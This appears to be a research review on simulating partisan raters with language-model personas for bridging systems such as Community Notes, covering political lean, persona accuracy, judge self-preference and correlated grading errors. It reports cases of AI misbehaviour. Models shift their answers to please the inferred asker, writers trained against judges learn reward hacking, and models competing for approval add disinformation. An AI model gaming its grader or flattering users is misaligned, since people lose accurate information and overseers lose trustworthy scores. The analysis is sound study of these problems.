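Models without political personas also respond to arguments differently from people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on how party cues and arguments shape opinions. The models' opinions mostly correlated weakly with people's across the experimental conditions, and some models declined to answer too often for a fair comparison.

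Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models played the original poster and judged the same replies. The models agreed only slightly with the real posters (Cohen's kappa of 0.08 to 0.18, with GPT-5.5 the highest). A human stranger might also struggle to predict what changes one particular person's mind. But the models agreed with each other much more than with people. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded better to new material.

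### From opinions to ratings of texts

Findings about survey opinions may not carry over fully to ratings of texts. Everyone who rates a note sees the same sources and wording, which gives both parties some shared reasons to like or dislike it. That should narrow the gap between the parties' ratings, unless a persona rejects anything that seems to favor the other side.

The most direct evidence comes from hate speech. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) took 96 social media comments that people had labeled as hateful or not, and compared the majority label among liberals with the majority label among conservatives. They then compared the labels that a liberal persona and a conservative persona gave the same comments.

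| | Agreement between liberals and conservatives (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B personas | 0.209 |
| Nemo 12B personas | 0.328 |
| Qwen 3 14B personas | 0.395 |

The personas disagreed far more than people did, so the exaggerated party gap appears in ratings of texts too, at least with these small open models. The method somewhat favors people, because Piot and Parapar left out every "unsure" label and a majority vote smooths over individual quirks in a way that one persona's label doesn't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Nemo's personas came close to human levels of agreement between men and women and between Black and white people, although they went wrong on ideology.

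Agreement rose to 0.710 when Llama instead predicted the other group's label, for example by playing a liberal and saying whether conservatives would find a comment hateful. But the same method gave 0.861 for men and women, well above the 0.649 between real men and women, so it may have erased genuine differences.

A better test compares the predictions with what the other group actually said. The match rose from 0.169 to 0.462 for conservative personas predicting liberals, but barely changed for liberal personas predicting conservatives (0.502 to 0.509). This partly supports the earlier evidence that models describe groups better than they role-play them.

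The gap also seems to depend on the text. When Civelli and colleagues tested extreme personas, the share of ordinary comments that Llama 3.1 70B called hateful ranged only from 31.5% for right-wing authoritarians to 36.7% for left-wing libertarians. On comments that attacked political groups, however, personas tended to defend their own side. The study didn't compare these results with ratings by humans from each side, so we can't tell whether the personas exaggerated. But the results suggest that the gap is widest on openly partisan texts, where a bridging score matters most.

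There is less evidence about the other three properties. On variety within groups, Sarumi and colleagues found that in one dataset a single persona resembled seven different human labelers. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) examined reactions to changes in a text by matching 332 simulated participants one-to-one with people who rated MSNBC opinion headlines and versions that a model had reworded to seem less biased. Models overestimated how well their own rewording worked, so a developer who tests small edits on simulated partisans could overestimate the edits' effect.

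None of these studies measured whether a persona's ratings of texts on different issues are more consistent than a real partisan's. If they are, personas would also distort the Community Notes algorithm's estimates of who disagrees with whom, because nearly all their disagreement would fall on a single left-right axis. Researchers could check by having personas rate many notes and fitting a model with two axes to the ratings. If personas are too consistent, the second axis should improve predictions of their ratings much less than it does for real raters.

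## Are conservatives simulated less faithfully than liberals?

Language models often simulate conservatives less faithfully than liberals, but which group they simulate worse depends heavily on the model and the question. There is much stronger evidence that models lean left when they aren't told which party to represent, but that doesn't establish how well they simulate conservatives when told to.

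### Three claims that are easy to confuse

- *A model's default answers lean left.* To show this, a researcher asks the model political questions without naming a party and compares its answers with those of surveyed voters.
- *Its conservative personas are less accurate.* This takes real answers from both parties to the same questions, and a separate error for each party.
- *Its conservative personas are more stereotyped.* Here the direction of the error matters as well as its size. Stereotyped conservatives are further from liberals than real conservatives are, or too much like one another.

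Suppose real liberals average 2 on a seven-point scale and real conservatives average 5. A model that answers 2 by default could still play a conservative accurately by answering 5. If it answers 4, the persona is inaccurate, but it is too moderate rather than stereotyped. Only an answer above 5 would support all three claims.

### How far left are the defaults?

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. To compare the models with voters, the researchers combined answers to 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 people into one score. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

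Every model scored on the Democratic side. The most conservative ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models leaned most liberal on subjects such as health care and climate. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters.

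The prompt told each model to pretend to be a US voter but didn't specify a party. A simulated jury of such voters would be a jury of Democrats. Removing the role-play instruction changed the answers only moderately. But when Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to vote on bills as members of Congress, the models spread out between the two parties, so the size of the Democratic lean depends on the role.

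*PoliticsBench* (2026) also found a liberal lean, using role-played scenarios. Eight models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits such as egalitarianism and 9.3 on conservative ones such as deference to authority.

If a model writes the persona's life story, it can also introduce a default political lean. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), 99.8% of the men and all of the women that GPT-4o-mini invented were liberal. Naming the party in the prompt should prevent the most obvious version of this problem.

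### Does the lean depend on who is asking?

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models adapt their answers to the person asking. They gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, and sometimes added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On 30 of the most divisive questions, they also had each model pick the answer the asker wanted to hear.

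| | No information about the asker | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' (range across models) | 70–77% | 85–93% | 14–43% |
| Model picks the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants (average) | 75% | 87% | 19% |

Adding one sentence that described the asker as conservative moved all six models to the Republican side on most questions, while describing the asker as progressive changed the answers much less. A model with a fixed ideology should give everyone the same answers. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. When they had the models describe who was asking a plain survey question, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the asker as an academic researcher barely changed the answers.

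On this account, part of the measured lean is deference to an imagined academic. There is strong evidence for deference but weaker evidence that it explains the default lean. Answers that are already 70–77% Democratic have little room to move further left, so the progressive sentence was bound to have a smaller effect. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign of deference. But there were only six models, and some of that correlation is arithmetic, because models that start further left have to move further to end up in the same place.

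Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the models' guesses about what an asker wants may not drive their answers. A model could also misread "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, in which case the test would partly measure role-play.

Newer models also adapt to the user's stated politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) described the user as liberal or conservative before asking the same policy questions. The two descriptions moved answers 0.61 points apart on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.83 to 1.48 for the open models. In a separate test of question wording, wording that favored the generally liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording that favored the other side moved them by only 0.23. So models don't always move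 more easily to the right, and the left-wing ceiling in the first experiment can't apply to every kind of prompt.

These experiments describe the user, whereas a simulation gives the model itself a persona. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in five models. The assigned persona affected a model's initial answers, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far those answers shifted in response to information about the user. A simulated conservative may therefore still drift toward the apparent politics of whoever wrote the prompt. The prompts for both camps should be identical apart from the persona and contain no clues about who wrote them.

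### Which party do models get wrong?

A model whose answers shift a long way when it plays a conservative isn't necessarily playing one well. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven models personas of varying strength and had them answer a 70-question political quiz. The strongest economically right-wing persona moved answers 52.0 points from the default on average, compared with 37.8 for the strongest left-wing one. The right-wing persona had further to go because most models started on the left. The left-wing persona still ended up closer to its end of the scale, at 7.9 points away, than the right-wing persona did, at 11.5. These distances don't measure realism, because few real voters are at the ends of the scale.

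Researchers need real people's answers to measure how realistic a simulation is. In *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had four models answer a three-option question on abortion as each of 2,457 Americans, using details such as the person's party, religion and income. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) gave models long invented life stories and compared their answers about how the parties see each other with those of real partisans. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) compared real and simulated warmth toward the Republican Party on a scale from 0 to 100.

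*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested whether models reproduce the gap between homeowners and renters within each party in an affordable-housing experiment. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) checked a simulator trained on survey data against 365 liberals and 215 conservatives. The table also includes the party chatbots that produced opinions on green products in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*.

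| Source and model | Measure | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | Share of answers correct | 0.65 | 0.40 | Republicans |
| Same, Llama 3.3 | Share of answers correct | 0.59 | 0.33 | Republicans |
| Same, Qwen2.5 | Share of answers correct | 0.33 | 0.53 | Democrats |
| Same, GPT-4o | Share of answers correct | 0.22 | 0.60 | Democrats |
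| *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, average of five models | Distance from real answers (0 is a perfect match) | 0.09 | 0.14 | Republicans |
| *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, GPT-3.5 | Error in warmth | 4.7 too cold | 20.1 too warm | Republicans |
| Same, GPT-4 | Error in warmth | 12.2 too warm | 15.8 too warm | Republicans |
| *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Qwen | Share of the real gap reproduced | 93% | 13% | Republicans |
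| Same, Phi | Share of the real gap reproduced | 106% | 21% | Republicans |
| *Beyond the Mean*, trained simulator | Distance from real answers | 0.31 | 0.27 | About equal |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, party chatbots | Error in standard deviations | 0.56 too favorable | 0.61 too unfavorable | About equal |

A model that leans left by default doesn't necessarily simulate conservatives less faithfully than liberals, and GPT-4o is the clearest example. Aldahoul and colleagues found it among the most liberal models, further left than the average strong Democrat. Yet on abortion, its simulated answers matched those of 60% of Republicans and only 22% of Democrats, which is worse than random guessing among three answers. It made Democrats too conservative. This is only one question, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o simulates Republicans better in general.

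The broadest evidence that conservatives are simulated less faithfully comes from *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. Across three surveys and 26 combinations of model and prompting method, the error was larger for Republicans in 55 of 78 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily because they reuse the same models and human answers, and on one survey the error was larger for Republicans in only 12 of 26. But when the personas were given the longest life stories, the average distance from the human answers was about 0.14 for Republicans and 0.09 to 0.10 for Democrats on all three surveys.

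The warmth figures are less convincing than they look, because they compare Republicans' feelings about their own party with Democrats' feelings about the opposing party. A fairer test would also compare each party's feelings about itself. The near-tie in *Beyond the Mean* is uncertain because the ranges of plausible values for the two groups overlap widely, and because the simulator scored 0.73 for liberals and 0.40 for conservatives on a measure of whether it preserved relationships between variables.

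Training on real survey answers may still improve simulations of both liberals and conservatives. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports consistent improvements across different groups, but reducing the error for every group doesn't necessarily close the gap between two of them.

The evidence supports a moderate tendency toward larger errors for Republicans, with enough exceptions that a designer should measure it for each model. Most of the models tested are old, and the tests used survey questions instead of ratings of notes. Even a moderate tendency matters for bridging, because an error about only one party shifts the midpoint between the two.

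### Are conservative personas more stereotyped?

The claim that conservatives are simulated less faithfully than liberals has less support. The chatbots in the table exaggerated both parties by nearly the same amount. In *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), 99.96% of GPT-3.5's simulated Democrats voted for Joe Biden and 99.22% of its simulated Republicans voted for Donald Trump.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* found something similar when GPT-4o simulated partisans rating each other's character. The gap between the parties' ratings was 2.2 to 2.3 times the typical spread of answers among people, and 3.6 to 3.8 times among the personas. The personas' ratio was higher because their answers varied too little, about equally in both parties, even though the gap was slightly too small. Models without chat training instead made partisans on both sides too mild about each other.

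When Jeoung and colleagues had six older models place the parties on political issues, the models exaggerated Democrats' positions more than Republicans'. The researchers measured how far each guess moved from the party's real average toward the answers most distinctive of that party. On the survey questions, the average shift was larger for Democrats in all six models. The size of the difference is unreliable because the results varied so much from question to question. The models were also describing the parties, not playing individual supporters.

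The housing experiment gives some support to the claim. The gap between homeowners and renters was larger among real Republicans than among real Democrats, but Qwen and Phi almost erased it among Republicans. Qwen also exaggerated the gap among independents.

*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) had personas based on real survey respondents choose friends from a list. Two small models gave personas too few Republican friends, even when the persona was Republican. Three other models exaggerated same-party friendships for both parties. Only the first error is specific to Republicans, and it concerns the personas' choice of friends, not their beliefs.

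### What people get wrong about the other party

People's guesses about the other party are also uneven. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans gave their views on buying environmentally friendly products and guessed the views of a typical member of the other party. Scores range from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support.

| | Real average | Chatbot's score | Chatbot's error (standard deviations) | Other party's error (standard deviations) |
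|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The average Republican was moderately in favor of green products, but Democrats guessed that the average Republican was against them. The Republican chatbot was closer to the truth than Democrats' guesses were. The Democratic chatbot was less accurate than Republicans' guesses about Democrats, but those guesses still became slightly more accurate after Republicans talked with it for ten minutes.

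This is a problem for anyone who checks personas by reading their answers. A Democrat might find an exaggerated Republican persona realistic, or reject an accurate one as too moderate. The experiment covered only environmental attitudes, and Republicans may misjudge more on other issues. Whichever party misjudges more, designers need real answers from the group they are simulating.

### Why might conservative personas be worse?

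One possible cause is the training text, which may contain fewer or poorer examples of how conservatives think. The results from *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* fit this explanation, because its models did worse on Republicans more often than not, even though nearly all of them lacked the later training that chatbots get. Another possible cause is that Republicans' answers to those particular surveys are harder to predict.

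*Later training*, which includes learning from human feedback, is a better explanation for the default lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. On the 2022 questions, the training moved the models 1.0 to 3.4 points to the left, and all three ended close to the average strong Democrat. Two had started near the center, though a model also scores as centrist if it gives a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from the effects of the other steps in later training.

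Later training also made the models' positions as consistent across issues as those of strong partisans, which could make personas from both parties too ideological. This training doesn't seem to be the main reason for larger errors on Republicans, since those errors appear without it. GPT-4o, which had this training, did worse on Democrats in two of the three surveys in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. Researchers could settle the question by having the same model play both parties before and after the training.

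*Variety within each party* can make a model more accurate for one party than the other, even if the model is unbiased. If 65% of Democrats but only 45% of Republicans give their party's most common answer, a model that always predicts that answer will be right more often about Democrats, although it treats the parties identically. But variety among the respondents would favor the same party in every model. In Qi and colleagues' test, two models did better on Democrats and two on Republicans with the same respondents, so variety can't be the whole explanation there. It also doesn't explain errors in a party's average warmth.

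The wording of the label also matters. Fu and colleagues described users with categories from a Pew survey. In six of 13 models, "Faith and Flag Conservatives" moved answers less far to the right than "Committed Conservatives" did, by 1.2 to 4.0 points on a scale from −10 to 10, even though Faith and Flag Conservatives are the more conservative group. When given the "Faith and Flag" label, the affected models tended to analyze the group from the outside. A designer who chose that label could conclude that a model is bad at simulating conservatives when a plainer description would have worked better. Left-wing labels can cause a similar problem. In the experiment by Bućan and colleagues, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the most radical left-wing persona than with a milder one.

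Some models fail to rate some prompts. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for only 59% of prompts that described the user, and more of the missing ratings came from prompts with a conservative user. If the same happens with personas and the program drops the failures, the conservative average will rest on fewer ratings, and only on the texts and descriptions for which the model gave a usable rating. Designers should therefore count missing ratings separately for each camp before comparing their averages.

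## What goes wrong when language models both write and grade a consensus?

When a language model writes notes that simulated partisans then rate, the same error can shape both a note and its score. This circularity can arise whether one model does both tasks or different models share a mistake. A simulated conservative that rates notes too favorably does limited harm when people write the notes, because they didn't write them to score well with it.

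Circularity can arise in three ways. First, the grader may give higher scores to text that reads like its own output. Second, the writer and the grader may share errors about what the other side accepts. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that conservatives accept any claim citing a police union will cite the union when it writes a note and rate the citation highly when it simulates a conservative. Third, a developer may train the writer to score well with the grader. The writer then learns to produce whatever the grader overrates, even if the two models had nothing in common at the start.

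A developer can avoid the last problem by not training the writing model on simulated scores. The other two can arise whenever someone asks the same model to draft a note and then predict how each party would rate it.

### Picking the best of 100 drafts

Even an unbiased grader overstates the quality of the draft it picks. Supernotes, for instance, takes the highest-scoring of 100 candidates for each post. Suppose the true quality of 100 drafts, meaning the score real raters would give them, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the grader's errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

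A draft's score is its quality plus the error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 0.35 above average. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead, and the winner's true quality is only about 0.18 above average.

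If q is the spread of true quality and e is the spread of the errors, then

winner's true quality = 2.51 × q² / √(q² + e²)

overstatement = 2.51 × e² / √(q² + e²)

| Spread of true quality | Spread of grading error | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

When all the drafts draw on the same facts and differ mainly in wording, the result is closer to the last row, where four-fifths of the winner's lead is error.

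In every row, the winner is still better than a draft picked at random. With both spreads at 0.1, increasing the number of drafts to 1,000 raises the winner's true quality from 0.18 to 0.23, although its score rises more, from 0.35 to 0.46.

Suppose that the writer and the grader share the mistake about police unions. Every draft cites the union, which adds 0.2 to the simulated right's approval and nothing to anyone else's, so each draft's midpoint rises by 0.1. The ranking stays the same, and the winner still leads the average score by 0.35. But the winner's score is now 0.45 above the true quality of an average draft, while its own true quality is still 0.18 above. A developer who knows the two spreads can correct for luck by halving the winner's lead over the average score. That correction doesn't remove the shared 0.1, because every draft has it and nothing in the scores distinguishes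 it from quality.

Selecting the highest-scoring draft can even lower quality if the grader gives higher scores to drafts that people dislike. If the grader's errors have a spread of 0.2 and a correlation of −0.6 with true quality, the winner's score is 0.40 above average, but its true quality is slightly lower than that of a randomly chosen draft.

### Does the grader prefer its own style?

A model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them, so researchers can't measure its preference for its own answers from those scores alone. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments that stand in for the true quality of each answer.

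Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether models favor answers from other models in their own family. Models from four open families compared pairs of answers, making 9,312 judgments in all, and no model judged its own answers. In all four families, answers did better with a judge from the same family than with the other judges, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Taking human judgments of quality into account did not reduce this lift. The lift was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, although an initial comparison had suggested that Qwen favored its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all. That difference mostly reflected the quality of the answers, since Qwen's were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

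Familiarity seems to explain part of the same-family effect. The judge found text from its own family about twice as predictable per token as text from other families. Adding predictability to the analysis cut the effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a cause.

Not every model favors its own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, very little of it in older Claude models, and the reverse in Llama 3 8B. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the leading models showed no strong tendency to go easier on their own families. Where the bias exists, hiding the writer's name does little to reduce it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing which model had written an answer made judges' self-preference about 8% smaller, so the judges were presumably reacting to the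 text itself.

None of these studies used partisan personas. But if a style preference belongs to the underlying model, it should raise the scores from both simulated camps, and a bridging formula can't filter it out as partisanship. An extra 0.05 from each side adds 0.05 to the midpoint. When one writer produces all the drafts, the preference has little effect on which draft wins. It matters more when AI-written notes compete with human-written ones, because it gives the AI-written notes an advantage that they may not have with real readers.

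### Headlines rewritten for conservatives

The best evidence on a shared false picture comes from *Can AI Debias the News?*, in which Feroz and Kunst had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite headlines and then simulate people reading them. They used ten opinion headlines with subheadings from the liberal outlet MSNBC. To make the test demanding, they chose the ten out of 20 that a separate group of conservatives trusted least.

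In the first experiment, o3-mini could only swap charged words for milder ones. One headline called a Trump order an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act and a "license to discriminate". The model changed these to a "criticism" and a "permission to discriminate". In the second experiment, it could restructure whole sentences to suit a conservative style of communication, and it changed the "attack" to a "stance" that was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

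The first experiment had 176 conservative participants, and the second had 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Each person read all ten headlines, seeing either the original or the rewritten version of each, chosen at random. Each simulated reader did the same task and matched a real participant in age, gender, race, trust in the media, cognitive flexibility, identification with their political group and familiarity with each topic.

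The table shows how much the rewriting changed the average rating, in points on a seven-point scale. "Bias" means bias against the reader's own side, so a negative number is an improvement.

| | Word swaps, conservatives: people | Word swaps, conservatives: o3-mini | Reframing, conservatives: people | Reframing, conservatives: o3-mini | Reframing, liberals: people | Reframing, liberals: o3-mini |
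|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Open to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Swapping words had no detectable effect on people. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their trust ran from −0.07 to 0.17, below the 0.27 that o3-mini predicted. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, and all five also predicted an improvement on all four questions.

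When another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side, they did notice a difference, rating the new one slightly less biased (59.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 63.1 for the original). But readers normally see only one version of a headline, and the difference was too small to matter in that case.

Reframing worked on conservatives, and the simulation got the direction right. The simulated changes in perceived bias and completeness were about two and a half times as large as the real ones, but the change in trust was fairly close. How much this would distort a bridging score depends on which question is used to measure approval. If it is trust, the midpoint of the two groups' gains is 0.28 for people and 0.32 for the simulation, a small error. If it is whether the headline tells the whole story, the midpoints are 0.11 and 0.34.

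Three of the six models (o3, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines. Real liberals rated the headlines no worse on any question and trusted them slightly more. A system relying on one of these three could therefore reject a rewrite that both sides would accept, and any of the six would overestimate how much word swaps help.

The models also mispredicted who would respond to reframing. All six predicted that it would have a larger effect on trust and openness among people who identify strongly with their political group. Five predicted the same for bias and four for completeness. Among real participants, strength of identification made no detectable difference, but trust in the media did. Reframing raised trust in the headlines by 0.36 points among people with low media trust (one standard deviation below average) and by 0.17 among people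 with high media trust. Conservatives simulated by o3-mini showed the opposite pattern, with a gain of 0.39 at low media trust and 0.70 at high. Shrinking all the simulated effects by the same proportion would make their average size more realistic, but it would not correct the errors about which readers respond most.

A preference for its own style can't fully explain o3-mini's mistake, because the other five models made the same mistake without having written the headlines. A shared assumption that charged wording drives conservatives' distrust is a better explanation. But all six models came from one company, and no human editor rewrote any of the headlines, so the experiment can't show whether simulated readers overrate only edits by a related model or edits of any kind.

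Ten headlines from one outlet are also a narrow sample, and all six models are now old. But GPT-5, the newest, exaggerated the most on three of the four questions in the second experiment, so there is little reason to think the problem was shrinking in newer models.

Reframing may also have changed what some headlines claimed. In a separate check, conservatives who compared the two versions said that reframing had changed a factual claim in 38.1% of cases, and word swaps in 24.0%. The main results held when adjusted for how similar people found the two versions. Even so, a language model that gains approval by softening the facts would be a serious problem for a system meant to correct misinformation.

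### Training a writer on predicted ratings

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback, which uses simulated ratings to train the model that writes the notes, not just to choose among finished drafts. The reward for each draft is the note intercept predicted from those ratings, so training makes the kinds of drafts with high predicted intercepts more common.

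Blandness is one of two dangers Li and colleagues describe that would exist even if the predictions were perfect. Suppose a draft that calls a rumor false would get 0.95 approval on the left and 0.45 on the right, while a draft that only points readers to the official figures would get 0.75 from both. The averages are 0.70 and 0.75, so training favors the vaguer note. Over thousands of posts, this could produce a model that never writes anything either side might dislike.

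To prevent this, Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding drafts that are stylistically unusual or that explore new ways of framing and researching a topic. But the extra reward would steer the writing model toward unusual notes, where the rating model's predictions are probably least reliable because it was trained on few examples of them.

The other danger is that a persuasive but false note is rewarded as much as a true one if both camps find it helpful. Li and colleagues expect this risk to grow as models improve, because a capable model can produce solid-looking evidence for nearly any claim. They suggest giving raters AI assistants that argue for and against a note, so that raters can judge it on more than how convincing it sounds.

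Imperfect predictions also create a circularity problem. A program that picks the best of 100 drafts can exploit only the grading errors among those 100, but in training, each round builds on the errors rewarded in the last. If the grader overrates drafts that cite a police union, the writing model produces more of them, and the next round rewards drafts that cite it more prominently. Once people's real approval of the drafts is about as high as it can get, the score can keep rising only through grading errors.

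In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained writing models against small judge models and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold standard" to score the results. By the end of training, the writing models got nearly the highest possible scores from the judges that had trained them. If those judges scored without reasoning first, the larger judge's scores revealed severe reward hacking, meaning that the writing models had learned to get high scores from their own judge without getting better. If the judges did reason first, the larger judge's scores rose as well.

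That is encouraging, but the gold standard was also a language model. Rising scores could mean that the writers had improved or that they had learned to produce something that both judges overrate. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which is consistent with either explanation, and only human ratings could distinguish between them.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked at what else changes when models compete for approval in simulated settings. In an election, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

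These rewards were for winning over an audience, whereas a bridging reward is for appealing to both sides of one. A bridging reward should discourage populist rhetoric that alienates half the raters, but it wouldn't discourage a falsehood that both halves like. The results therefore support the warning about persuasive but false notes more than the one about blandness.

### Does a grader from another company help?

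Using a different model as the grader should remove most of the bias toward the writing model's own style. It helps much less with errors that both models make, at least among the best models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often than others, but more accurate models shared more of their errors even across companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, a model simulating a conservative rater could approve a note that misjudges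 conservatives if it shares that mistake with the model that wrote the note.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using models from different companies made almost no difference. GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

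Pairing a leading model with a small open one worked better, with a correlation of 0.07. The table applies these figures to the earlier example, in which the best of 100 drafts scores 0.35 above average but is really only 0.18 above. It shows the score a second grader would give the winner, assuming both graders' errors have the same spread.

| Second grader | Correlation with the first grader's errors | Second grader's expected score for the winner |
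|---|---|---|
| One with unrelated errors | 0 | 0.18 |
| A small open model | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| A leading model from the same company | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| A leading model from another company | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| The first grader again | 1 | 0.35 |

On these assumptions, a second leading model would reveal a bit more than half of the overstatement, and a small open model nearly all of it. But the open models were right only 66% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the six leading models, so their scores are useful for checking the average of many winners but not for judging one note.

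Combining both kinds of model helps less than one might expect from the table. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to the six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the larger panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

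Using a different kind of automated judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

These studies used questions with an agreed answer, not predictions of how partisans would react. If most models have learned the same stereotype of a conservative from similar training text, their errors about conservatives could be even more correlated. This is a guess, since none of these studies measured it.

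### The Habermas Machine

One well-known system has a model write statements and another model grade them, but avoids much of the circularity because people judge the results. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps small groups in the UK, usually of five people, find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process has five steps:

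1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion.
2. One model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's paragraph.
4. A program treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election. It uses a voting rule under which several similar drafts don't split the vote.
5. The group ranks the statements that come out of this process and writes criticisms of its favorite, and the system uses those to draft a revised set.

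Both models began as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, so they could easily have shared errors. But the predictor then learned from real participants' rankings of statements like these, and it bases its predictions on what a particular person wrote instead of a party label. The writer learned from statements that participants had rated highly, not from the predictor's scores, so it lacked the most direct route for picking up the predictor's mistakes.

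To test the system, Tessler and colleagues made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. This is a modest success against amateur mediators, but it is based on people's judgments rather than simulated scores.

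Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The small trained predictor also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only prompted. So a model's predictions can be good enough for choosing what people see, even when nobody would want to rely on them for the final verdict.

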